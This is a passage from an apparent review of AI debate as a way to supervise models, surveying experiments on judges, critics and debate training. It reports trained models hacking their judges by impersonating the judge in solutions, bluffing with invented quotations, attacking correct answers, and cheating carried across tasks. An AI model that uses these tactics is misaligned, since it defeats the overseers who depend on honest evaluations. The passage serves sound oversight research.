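| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the large Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate. In plain accuracy, the three gains were about 8 to 11 points.

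Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's objection instead of summarising it like testimony. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped, and both failed in the other two. A more obvious predictor, whether the debater model is better at checking solutions than at producing them, didn't distinguish the pairings, because this was true of every debater, including those in the pairings that gained nothing.

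Where debate helped, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. False positives matter most for training because each one rewards the policy for a wrong answer. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program failed.

The study covers only five pairings, and both conditions held or failed together, so it can't show whether each condition is necessary or whether both reflect more capable models. The table also makes the evidence that judges checked the critic look clearer than it is. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended within 3 points of the critic's. That would also happen if the judge had copied the critic's verdict, which would make the judge only as safe as the critic.

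This format is also less adversarial than the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, because the critic may agree with the proposer and both may win. In the successful pairings, a judge who read only the solution and the critic's opening statement agreed 94% to 99% of the time with the verdict reached after rebuttals. Leaving out the rebuttals therefore saves resources with no measurable loss at this stage, but Elasky and colleagues point out that rebuttals might still matter in training.

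The choice of baseline can also change the conclusion. When the researchers later added mathematics problems, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.746 with debate between gpt-oss models and 0.682 with consultancy. But a judge who read only the proposed solution scored 0.750. The consultant's defence had misled the judge, and debate only brought the score back to about what it was with the solution alone.

### A few fact-checks can make things worse

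A judge who can check a few claims falls between one who sees everything and one who sees nothing. A small experiment posted on a forum in 2026 found that some checking was worse than none, contrary to what one would expect.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them, such as whether a blockade had strengthened one country against another. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the descriptions, debated each question three times, with one copy defending a wrong answer. The judge could not read the descriptions, but it could ask another model a limited number of times whether the text supported a statement.

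| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

The figures show how often the dishonest debater won. Both judges did worse with any of these limited numbers of checks than with no checks. With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes, though it judged only 39 debates.

The transcripts showed two causes. Sometimes the judge checked a statement by the honest debater that was true or nearly true, and the checking model returned "no". In one case, the text recorded that a penalty had been paid but didn't mention whether anyone had disputed it. The judge checked whether the text stated that the penalty was paid "without dispute", got a "no", and counted this against the honest debater. This was the more common problem for the larger judge. The smaller judge more often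 checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took the confirmation as support for the whole argument.

The checking model's wrong answers are partly a design flaw, since it should have replied that the text did not address the point. The irrelevant confirmations are harder to dismiss, because when the judge can check only one or two claims, a debater has an incentive to fill its case with true statements that don't settle the question.

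The 1.9% figure is odd because it means a judge who knew nothing about these continents, and couldn't check anything, was right 98% of the time. Either the dishonest debater was very weak or the wrong answers were easy to recognise. The experiment didn't include a judge who saw only the two answers, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

### Judges who already believe something

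The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* hadn't read the stories being debated, so they began without strong views. The paper notes that results might differ for judges who had them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* studied this question in 2025 with debates about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people hold strong prior beliefs.

Carro and colleagues tested this on 507 people and a range of model judges. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about and wrote ten pairs of specific claims for each, one true and one false. A judge's general belief about a topic can influence which claim seems true. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. About half of the judges started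 with the correct general belief and the rest with the wrong one. The judges chose between the two claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again.

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after) but made people more confident. The debate figures fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. That is a real improvement, but 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also began ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more errors to correct.

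After the debate, some people answered a question about a related claim instead of the one debated. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 58.4%. That figure isn't clearly above chance either, so it doesn't establish that the debate corrected the underlying belief.

As in the story experiments, confident verdicts were more reliable. Among people who judged debates alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% were right after reading the debate. Among those at least 75% confident, 74% were right.

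The model judges mostly gained little. These are their results when the researchers gave them no particular belief to start from:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. The models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so they had little to learn from a debate, and a capable opponent had three chances to talk them out of a right answer. In the story experiments, by contrast, a judge who was guessing could only improve. This difference in what the judges knew beforehand explains much of the apparent conflict between the two sets of results.

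Carro and colleagues also instructed judge models to adopt a correct or an incorrect general belief. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate made both groups more entrenched. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with the correct belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with the incorrect one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, accuracy among judges with the incorrect belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the model to answer from the assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that stuck to its assigned belief may just have been following the first instruction.

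### Do more judges help?

Voudouris, Witte and Akata had proposed diverse juries to protect against judge hacking. Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of panel, and voting worked best for people. When the researchers grouped individual verdicts and took the majority, the share of correct decisions rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

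The benefit of a majority vote depends on independent errors, as with the pooled evidence in prover–estimator debate. If three people are each right 57.6% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 61% of the time. With seven people, this rises to 66%. If each person is right less than half the time, the majority is right less often than any one of them.

In groups of people, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% when they read the debate, but did not rise further when they discussed it (62.2%). People who deliberated with two language models became slightly more accurate after the discussion, but the change could easily be due to chance.

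Voting did not reliably help panels of models, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of this drop came from panels in which two of the three judges had started with the correct belief.

The researchers traced this to conformity. In panels of three copies of the same judge that didn't have to agree, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for a judge in the majority. Minority judges who started with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. The discussion therefore did not favour the truth, although the argument for debate implies that it should.

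Panels that mixed different models did better. In mixed panels of seven, 27.8% of minority judges who were wrong switched to the right answer, while only 11.1% of those who were right switched to the wrong one, and deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers had also assigned these judges personas with different ages, occupations and other personal details, so the benefit may not come from mixing models. They did not test voting in mixed panels, although voting had worked best for people.

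### Style can move a verdict

In all these debates, both sides argued as well as they could. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave one side a rhetorical advantage and measured its effect. Two models argued over who had committed the crime in a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both had to stick to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches using one of four devices: anchoring the reader with an early favourable point, logical fallacies, needless jargon, or extra length. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and chose who they thought was guilty, earning a 50-cent bonus if they were right.

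On average, the devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In an otherwise even debate, the side with the device would win about 59% of the time. Moving the device to the other side would change each side's chance of winning by about 17 percentage points.

The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant by itself, because only a fraction of the judges saw each one. The study is therefore evidence that such devices work as a group, but not that any particular one does.

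The 8.6 points probably overstate what a typical attempt would achieve, because Liu and colleagues selected the debates for success before showing them to people. They tested each rewritten debate on six language models and kept it only if it moved at least one model's verdict towards the side with the device and none the other way. If it failed, they generated a new version. This selection is fairly realistic, since a model in training would also keep what works.

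The design also removed much of the protection that debate is supposed to offer. The researchers rewrote only one side, so the opponent's rebuttal still replied to the original speech and could not point out the added fallacy or padding. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to rhetoric that goes unanswered. No debate gave both sides a device, so we don't know whether the effects would cancel out between two equally skilled debaters.

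The 88 participants who correctly identified which side had the manipulative device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This hints that it might help if an opponent exposed the device. But participants were asked to identify the side after giving their verdict, and those who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. They attribute this difference to speaking order. However, there were only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the first two may just have been easier. Average accuracy was close to what guessing would give, which suggests that these debates gave people little help in finding the culprit.

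### The gap between judge and debaters

Several researchers suspect that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is neither too small nor too large. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate on tasks without hidden text could lower accuracy when the judge was either the same model as the debaters or much weaker. Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern in their results, where Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to learn much from them, and the small open models may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. Human judges presumably had the largest gap and still benefited from debate, but people differ from models in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question. Carro and colleagues also did not vary the gap independently.

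*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports an experiment that varied the models' general ability, using questions about common misconceptions. More capable judges got better results, but making the debaters more capable made no difference, presumably because both sides improved together. This suggests that the results depend on the judge's own ability rather than on the gap between judge and debaters. The experiment assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other.

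These studies also define the gap differently. Khan and colleagues define it as access to a story, and Carro and colleagues as a difference in scores on general benchmarks. Elasky and colleagues measure the critic's advantage over the judge on the same solutions being assessed. This definition is the most useful for developers because anyone with a sample of problems and an answer key can measure the gap before relying on debate.

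### What the accuracy figures measure

In the story experiments, a judge chooses between one right answer and one wrong one, so the judge only has to find the right side somewhat more convincing. A judge that gives rewards in training usually has a harder task, because it must decide whether a single answer is good enough, and every answer it sees may be wrong. Results from the easier task are weak evidence of how often the judge would approve wrong answers in the harder one.

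The debates in these experiments are also looser than those in the theory. The judge reads whole speeches and forms an overall impression, whereas in the theory each turn narrows the dispute until the judge settles one simple claim. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines where this looser form stops working.

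Finally, the figures are averages over questions that the researchers chose. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters defended assigned statements, and that the results do not cover the worst claims a debater could find. A debater trained on the judge's verdicts could search for those claims, much as best-of-n finds the rare wrong answers that a judge overrates.

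## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

Most of the debaters in these tests were not trained on their judge's verdicts, so they had no chance to learn what the judge gets wrong. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of research on supervising models that can do what their supervisors can't. Three experiments in 2026 optimised debaters for the judge's approval, two with reinforcement learning and one with best-of-n selection. Proposals improved in all three, but in both reinforcement learning experiments the critic also learned to fool the judge.

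### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on half of a set of problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, and tested it on the other half. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout.

The baseline is ordinary RLAIF. In the debate version, a critic writes a short critique of the solution before the judge votes. One model plays both proposer and critic under different instructions, and each role gets about half of each training batch. RLVR with the answer key provides a rough upper limit on what training could achieve.

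Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy on the held-out problems peaked and then fell. The model learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed, and to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

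With a critic, solutions from late in training showed none of this impersonation, though the model still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Accuracy rose more slowly than in the baseline but reached a higher peak and stayed near it.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| RLAIF, no critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 77.3% |

The paper's main figure, a "45% performance gap recovered", is debate's gain over the baseline divided by RLVR's gain over the baseline:

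(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This percentage is less certain than the ranking, because the RLVR figure comes from a single run. If that run had peaked one point higher, the share would be 37%, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. The baseline figure pools three runs and the debate figure pools four. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

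They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop.

However, the debate version trained more slowly. To keep its training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower training alone would delay overoptimisation. A baseline trained equally slowly would show how much of the plateau is due to the critic.

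Some evidence suggests that the debaters had finished learning and were not just learning slowly. The researchers took proposers and critics from different points in one run and had them debate each other. Proposers improved until about 40% of the way through training and critics until about 25%, after which neither improved consistently. The models also showed no clear sign of cycling through the same strategies, which Irving and colleagues had worried about in 2018.

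### Measuring the judge's reliability

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts follow the answer key. Let TP be the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

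The result is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Here are three invented judges, each assessing 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good | 63 | 9 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Credulous | 69 | 27 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Harsh | 21 | 0 | 51% | 0.34 |

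Like macro-F1, MCC shows when a judge approves nearly everything. It also falls when a judge becomes too harsh, so it can detect hacking by a critic as well as by a proposer.

In the baseline runs, the judge's MCC fell steadily as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

### The critic needed a word limit

Debate in its original form didn't produce this result. In preliminary runs, the researchers let the critic write as much as it liked. Its critiques grew much longer, the judge was biased towards length, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Kenton and colleagues' blog post about their paper.

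They therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised any excess in proportion to its length. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, though the proposer's accuracy held up.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. This substantially qualifies the headline result, because the opponent stopped the proposer from exploiting the judge, but only a rule imposed from outside stopped the opponent from doing the same. The rule's 100-word limit may also be too low to explain a subtle error to a judge that couldn't find it.

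The critic has a structural advantage too. It sees the solution before it writes, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack.

This failure is easy to notice, even without an answer key, because the proposer's average reward falls towards zero when the critic wins nearly every debate. The baseline's failure is harder to notice because its reward rises, as it would if training were succeeding.

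Even within the limit, the critic was a less careful reviewer than the theory assumes. Its best strategy was to point out steps that the solution had actually skipped. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, which sometimes earned it a vote or two but rarely a majority. In some runs, the critic was told to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Critics with openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way, so the reward had overridden the instructions.

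### A weaker judge and a right of reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. This made it unlikely to solve the problems by itself, so it had to rely on the debaters. The researchers compared three set-ups: a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with a critique and a rebuttal.

With each extra turn, the judge stayed reliable for longer and accuracy was higher. The weakened judge with a rebuttal led to almost the same accuracy as the normal judge with only a critique. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but fell at a similar rate, so Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal had brought no advantage.

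Letting the proposer reply didn't make the debates more honest. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer replied with bold type, capitals and accusations of its own. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when given both sides than when given only the critique. Perhaps the opposing bluffs partly cancel out, so the judge relies more on the calculations, but Kenton and colleagues say they don't understand why debate keeps the judge stable.

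The researchers also tried telling the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it complied, sometimes writing that it was supposed to be wrong. Training then brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak for each set-up. This also happened without a critic, so it is mainly evidence that reward can override a prompt. As the researchers acknowledge, an instruction to misbehave is also much easier to remove than a habit learned in training.

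### Remedies that failed without an opponent

Kenton and colleagues also tried two changes simpler than debate. In the first, the judge saw two of the model's solutions side by side and rewarded the one it judged better. They hoped that a correct solution would make a wrong one look less convincing. But the policy learned to hack this judge faster than the ordinary one, because the judge often preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Neither solution explained what was wrong with the other, as an opponent in a debate would.

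In the second, the model had to write its solution in short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took up effort the model needed for the mathematics.

Another experiment suggests why fixing individual tricks may not be enough. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained with RLVR overfitted and did worse on new problems. The ability to please the judge carried over to new problems much better. A mathematical method may help with only a few problems, while a comment that impersonates the judge can go into any solution. Even a small number of hackable tasks could therefore teach a model tricks that work on many others.

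Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the answer key on solutions from a fixed model. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely, or its votes may have been too noisy, for the critic to learn from them. Either way, a more knowledgeable critic doesn't automatically lead to better verdicts.

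### A critic that attacked correct answers

Lennie Wells, Joan Velja, Shi Feng and Jacob Pfau ran a similar experiment in 2026, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder questions in MATH, a standard set of competition maths problems. The judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or an untrained copy of the Qwen model.

The study compared RLVR, a version with no critic, and two forms of debate. In the shorter form, the critic replied once to the proposal. In the longer form, the proposer could answer the critic, who then gave the final reply.

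The share of correct proposals on held-out problems rose in every version. With the weak judge, the debate runs ended with a share between those of the no-critic version and RLVR, as the researchers had expected. With the Qwen judge, the versions were hard to tell apart, because that judge recognised correct solutions almost perfectly from the start and a critic could improve little on that.

The verdicts became less accurate even though the proposals improved. In the longer debates with the weak judge, agreement with the answer key dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge had begun to reject correct proposals. The critic had learned to harshly criticise every solution, for example by insisting that it was not a complete proof. It also learned to agree with the proposal in its first turn and then attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer respond.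 The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

Wells and colleagues blame the debate rules. Their critic gained from every rejection, even when the proposal was correct, and it spoke last. The critic of Kenton and colleagues had the same incentive and also spoke last in the two-turn version. The word limit may therefore explain much of the difference between the two results.

The evidence that debate helped is weaker here. The published curves come from one random seed, and the researchers had put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the version without a critic. Accuracy never fell without a critic, so the experiment also can't show that a critic prevents a decline. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model had almost mastered MATH before training. They think this is why the team weakened it by capping its reasoning at 768 tokens. Some of the improvement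 could therefore come from the model learning to fit its solutions within that limit.

### Selection as a stand-in for training

Reinforcement learning with two players takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to its settings, so researchers at Arcadia Alignment looked for a less compute-intensive way to find out which parts of a debate are useful. For each question, they had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each debate's score was the judge's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct.

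They could use this pool to calculate the effect of best-of-n on each player separately. For a critic that picks the best of ten critiques, they first calculated each solution's average score when the critic picks whichever of ten random critiques lowers the score most. They then applied best-of-n to the solutions using these scores and checked how often the selected solution was right.

The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning switched off, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check) and ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about patterns in coloured grids). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet solved sometimes, but no more than 60% of the time.

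Selecting solutions on the judge's score alone made the programs and Lean proofs more convincing but less often correct. It raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 points. For the programs and proofs, adding a critic lowered the judge's approval and raised accuracy.

Debate might help simply because the models do more work. To test this, the researchers let the proposer think at greater length, matching the longest debates. Debate still did better on the programs and puzzles, but extra thinking helped more on the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on the programs and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

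By contrast, choosing the best of ten critiques barely changed accuracy compared with using a single unselected critique. This held on average for all three task sets and for several judges.

Some questions differed from the average. On five of the ten programming questions, stronger selection of critiques did help, because the selected critic could give an input on which the program failed. On another question, no critique contained a working counterexample, and selection made the result worse by favouring critiques that were merely persuasive.

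One of the successful examples is less clear-cut than it looks. The task is to find the average number of moves a random walker on a star-shaped network takes to visit every point. A program used a formula guessed from a single sample. For a star with two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. An unselected critique also calculated 6 for this case and concluded that the formula matched by accident. The judge then gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A selected critique calculated 4 and declared the formula refuted, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

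The correct average is 5. The first move reaches one end, the second returns to the centre, and finding the other end from there takes three more moves on average. Both critiques miscalculated this average. The selected critique led the judge to the right verdict with a counterexample that used a good input but got the arithmetic wrong. Selecting critiques by the judge's score can't distinguish this from a correct calculation.

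### Can proposals improve while verdicts get worse?

The three experiments differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n, up to 20 |
| Tasks | Hard competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | 28 programs, proofs and puzzles |
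| Accuracy without a critic | Rises, then falls | Rises | Falls on two task sets, rises on one |
| Accuracy with a critic | Rises to a plateau | Rises | Rises |
| Judge with a critic | Stable, given a word limit | Rejects more and more right answers | Approves fewer solutions |

Wells and colleagues' training runs count as worsening reward hacking by Kenton's definition, even though the proposals improved. Both can happen because training depends on whether right solutions receive more reward than wrong ones, not on how often the judge's verdict is correct.

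The harsh judge from the earlier example accepts 30% of right answers and no wrong ones, so a right answer earns 0.3 more on average than a wrong one. The credulous judge accepts 99% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, so the difference is only 0.09. The harsh judge is correct far less often (51% against 72%), yet it gives the proposer a much stronger incentive to be right. Wells and colleagues also compared each proposal's reward with the average for the same problem. If a critic lowers the judge's approval of right and wrong proposals by the same amount, this comparison doesn't change.

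Training models to win debates starts to do harm when the critic can get any solution rejected, because the proposer then gets the same reward whatever it writes. Something close to this happened when Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, and accuracy collapsed.

Whether bad verdicts are acceptable depends on which part of the debate the developers plan to use. Kenton and colleagues explain in their blog post that, after training, they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a critic can lie and still serve its purpose, as long as the first answers are correct and well behaved.

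This is a reasonable standard for the answers, but in this experiment the same weights produced both the solutions and the bluffs, so developers can't discard the critic and keep the solver. The model may keep the ability to bluff after developers stop using it as a critic. Hacker-Opus, which Anthropic deliberately trained to seek reward, carried its cheating from one graded task to others. Nobody has tested whether a debate-trained model does something similar when it reviews a colleague's code or reports on its own work. Using separate weights would reduce this concern but double the memory needed.

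A critic that raises spurious objections also makes the debates useless for anything except training. Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers could sometimes run a full debate after training to catch bad behaviour, but a judge that has started to reject correct work would raise too many false alarms. They admit that the critic's behaviour doesn't inspire confidence. In an outside review of both training experiments, Carro and colleagues call debate promising but the exploitation of judges an open problem.

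### Does the critic have to learn?

The original argument for debate relies on two players that improve together. Preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues support this. Results with a critic that didn't learn were similar to the baseline or worse, and the team concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. However, Arcadia Alignment found that a prompted critic was enough without training. Elasky and colleagues found the same in their tests without training, provided that the critic could recognise correct solutions better than the judge.

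The difference in optimisation pressure could explain much of this disagreement. A fixed critic and a fixed judge together form one fixed scoring procedure, which is harder to fool than the judge alone but has blind spots of its own. Choosing the best of 20 solutions corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 2, which may not be enough to find those blind spots. Long training can find them, and only a critic that adapts can then correct for them.

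Best-of-n also chooses solutions separately for each question, so it can't learn that the same impersonation works on every problem and build on it, as the RLAIF baseline did. Arcadia's researchers point out this limitation.

Their test also had little room to show a benefit, because accuracy on some tasks was already close to the maximum once a critic was present. The estimates became noisier as selection got stronger, because they depended on fewer of the sampled critiques. With ten questions in a set, going from always wrong to always right on one question moves the average by ten points. The researchers conclude that they can't tell from their results whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

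A follow-up analysis offers another explanation for their result. With ten critiques, one can average the judge's score over all of them, which gives a steadier estimate of how good the solution is, or keep only the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect. Picking the most damaging critique added very little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. In these tests, the critic mostly helped by giving the judge several more looks at the solution.

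The evidence on the other side is also incomplete. Kenton and colleagues mention their fixed-critic runs and their runs that allowed draws in a single sentence, with no figures for either. The fixed critics were models called through an API, so they may have differed from the trained critic in other ways besides not learning. A direct test would train a proposer against a fixed copy of its own starting model, with the same word limit and judge, for long enough that the proposer could find that critic's weaknesses.

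### Only tasks with an answer key

Every task in the three experiments has an answer that software can check. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, using such tasks may have made debate look worse. The judge ruled only on the final answer, so even after the critic had exposed a false step, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was right. Debate was supposed to spare the judge that work by narrowing the dispute to one point.

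In other ways, mathematics is a favourable case, because a judge can settle a disputed calculation by following the steps carefully. A judge deciding whether a research plan is sensible or a summary is fair may have nothing comparable to check. Kenton and colleagues expect sound arguments to be much harder to tell from plausible ones in such disputes.

They propose to extend the work to such tasks by using a stronger model, kept out of training, in place of the answer key. Liu and colleagues had measured their policies in much the same way, and their stronger judge gave high scores to refusals that cited an invented rule.

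## What can keep a judge's approval tied to the truth?

When training exploits a judge, developers can optimise less, retrain the judge, add more judges, make the work easier to check, or compare some verdicts with the truth. Most of these remedies need some ground truth, which is scarce in the tasks where developers rely on a judge.

### Stopping early

Stopping training when accuracy peaks would avoid the damage, but neither the reward nor the training loss shows when that happens. *EvalStop* (2026), which simulates a platform running many RLHF jobs, notes that the loss never rises in either healthy or hacked runs. Its method instead relies on frequent scores from an outside evaluation. When evaluations came only after every 30% of a run, the method detected hacking so late that it saved less than 1% of the running time.

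Developers can't reuse a stopping point from an earlier run either. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and found that when hacking began depended on the training recipe, chance, and the model's initial tendency to hack. Hacking began sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem, and putting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse.

Some kinds of hacking leave signs in the outputs. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic hacking detector to decide when to stop training, and its model did better than one trained with a KL penalty, though that comparison relies on another judge, GPT-4. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a software agent dated the onset of hacking by comparing outputs from many points in training and narrowing the interval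 in which they changed. This worked in three cases, but in most of them the policy had adopted a telltale word, structure or template, and a subtle error in a proof might leave no such trace.

### Quantilizers

Developers can also limit how strongly they select on the score. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one way to do this, the quantilizer, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks outputs from a trusted distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

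A quantilizer picks at random from the fraction q of a trusted distribution that the judge rates highest. This makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so the expected harm can't exceed 1/q times its original level. If the quantilizer picks from the top 10%, it does at most ten times the original expected harm, whatever errors the judge makes.

In the earlier example, half of the model's answers are correct, and the 2% that are polished but wrong get the highest scores. Picking at random from the top half gives a correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 88% for best-of-n at its peak. Picking from the top 10% gives a correct answer 80% of the time, and the top 2% contains only polished wrong answers. To choose q well, a developer would have to know roughly how common the polished wrong answers are, and they can't learn this from the judge's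 scores.

*Embedded Agency* compares the method to taking a random apple from a large heap containing one rotten apple, and raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. For a language model, the obvious choice is the model before training, but its ordinary outputs may already contain many convincing errors. The method also limits benefit as well as harm. If the starting model finds a brilliant proof once in a million attempts, the top-10% quantilizer finds it at most once in 100,000.

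Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, partly because the limits on how much more likely harm can become multiply across steps. Choosing from the top 10% at each of three steps can make a harmful sequence 1,000 times as likely.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when the guarantee holds if the trusted distribution comes from human demonstrations. He split an action's true value into its proxy score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages −k across the demonstrations, a quantilizer's average true value is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. If the hidden part has no upper limit, this guarantee fails, because large hidden benefits in some demonstrations can offset equally large hidden harms in others.

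Carey then tried quantilizers in three simulated tasks where maximising the score led to absurd behaviour. For example, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over. Quantilizers did better than full optimisation in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations only in the robot task, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to meet the conditions for the guarantee.

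### Retraining the judge

All these methods leave the judge's errors in place. A judge that keeps learning could correct them as the policy finds them.

A forum post from August 2026 describes a test of this that extended the hidden-pixel game of Irving and colleagues. The researchers divided each image into 36 squares and showed the judge, a small neural network, only four. In consultancy, one player named what the image showed and picked the four squares that best supported its answer. In debate, an opponent picked two of the four squares and tried to lower the judge's score for that answer. The players searched through the possible choices instead of learning. The researchers used quantilizers to vary how strongly the players optimised, from picking squares at random at zero power to always making the best choice at full power.

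The main measure was how often the named answer was right, on six versions of three standard image collections. Against a frozen judge trained on random squares, the consultant's accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points as its power grew, while debate's accuracy stayed roughly flat. But debate was at most 2.9 points more accurate than a consultant with zero power, and the lead was less than one point on four of the six versions.

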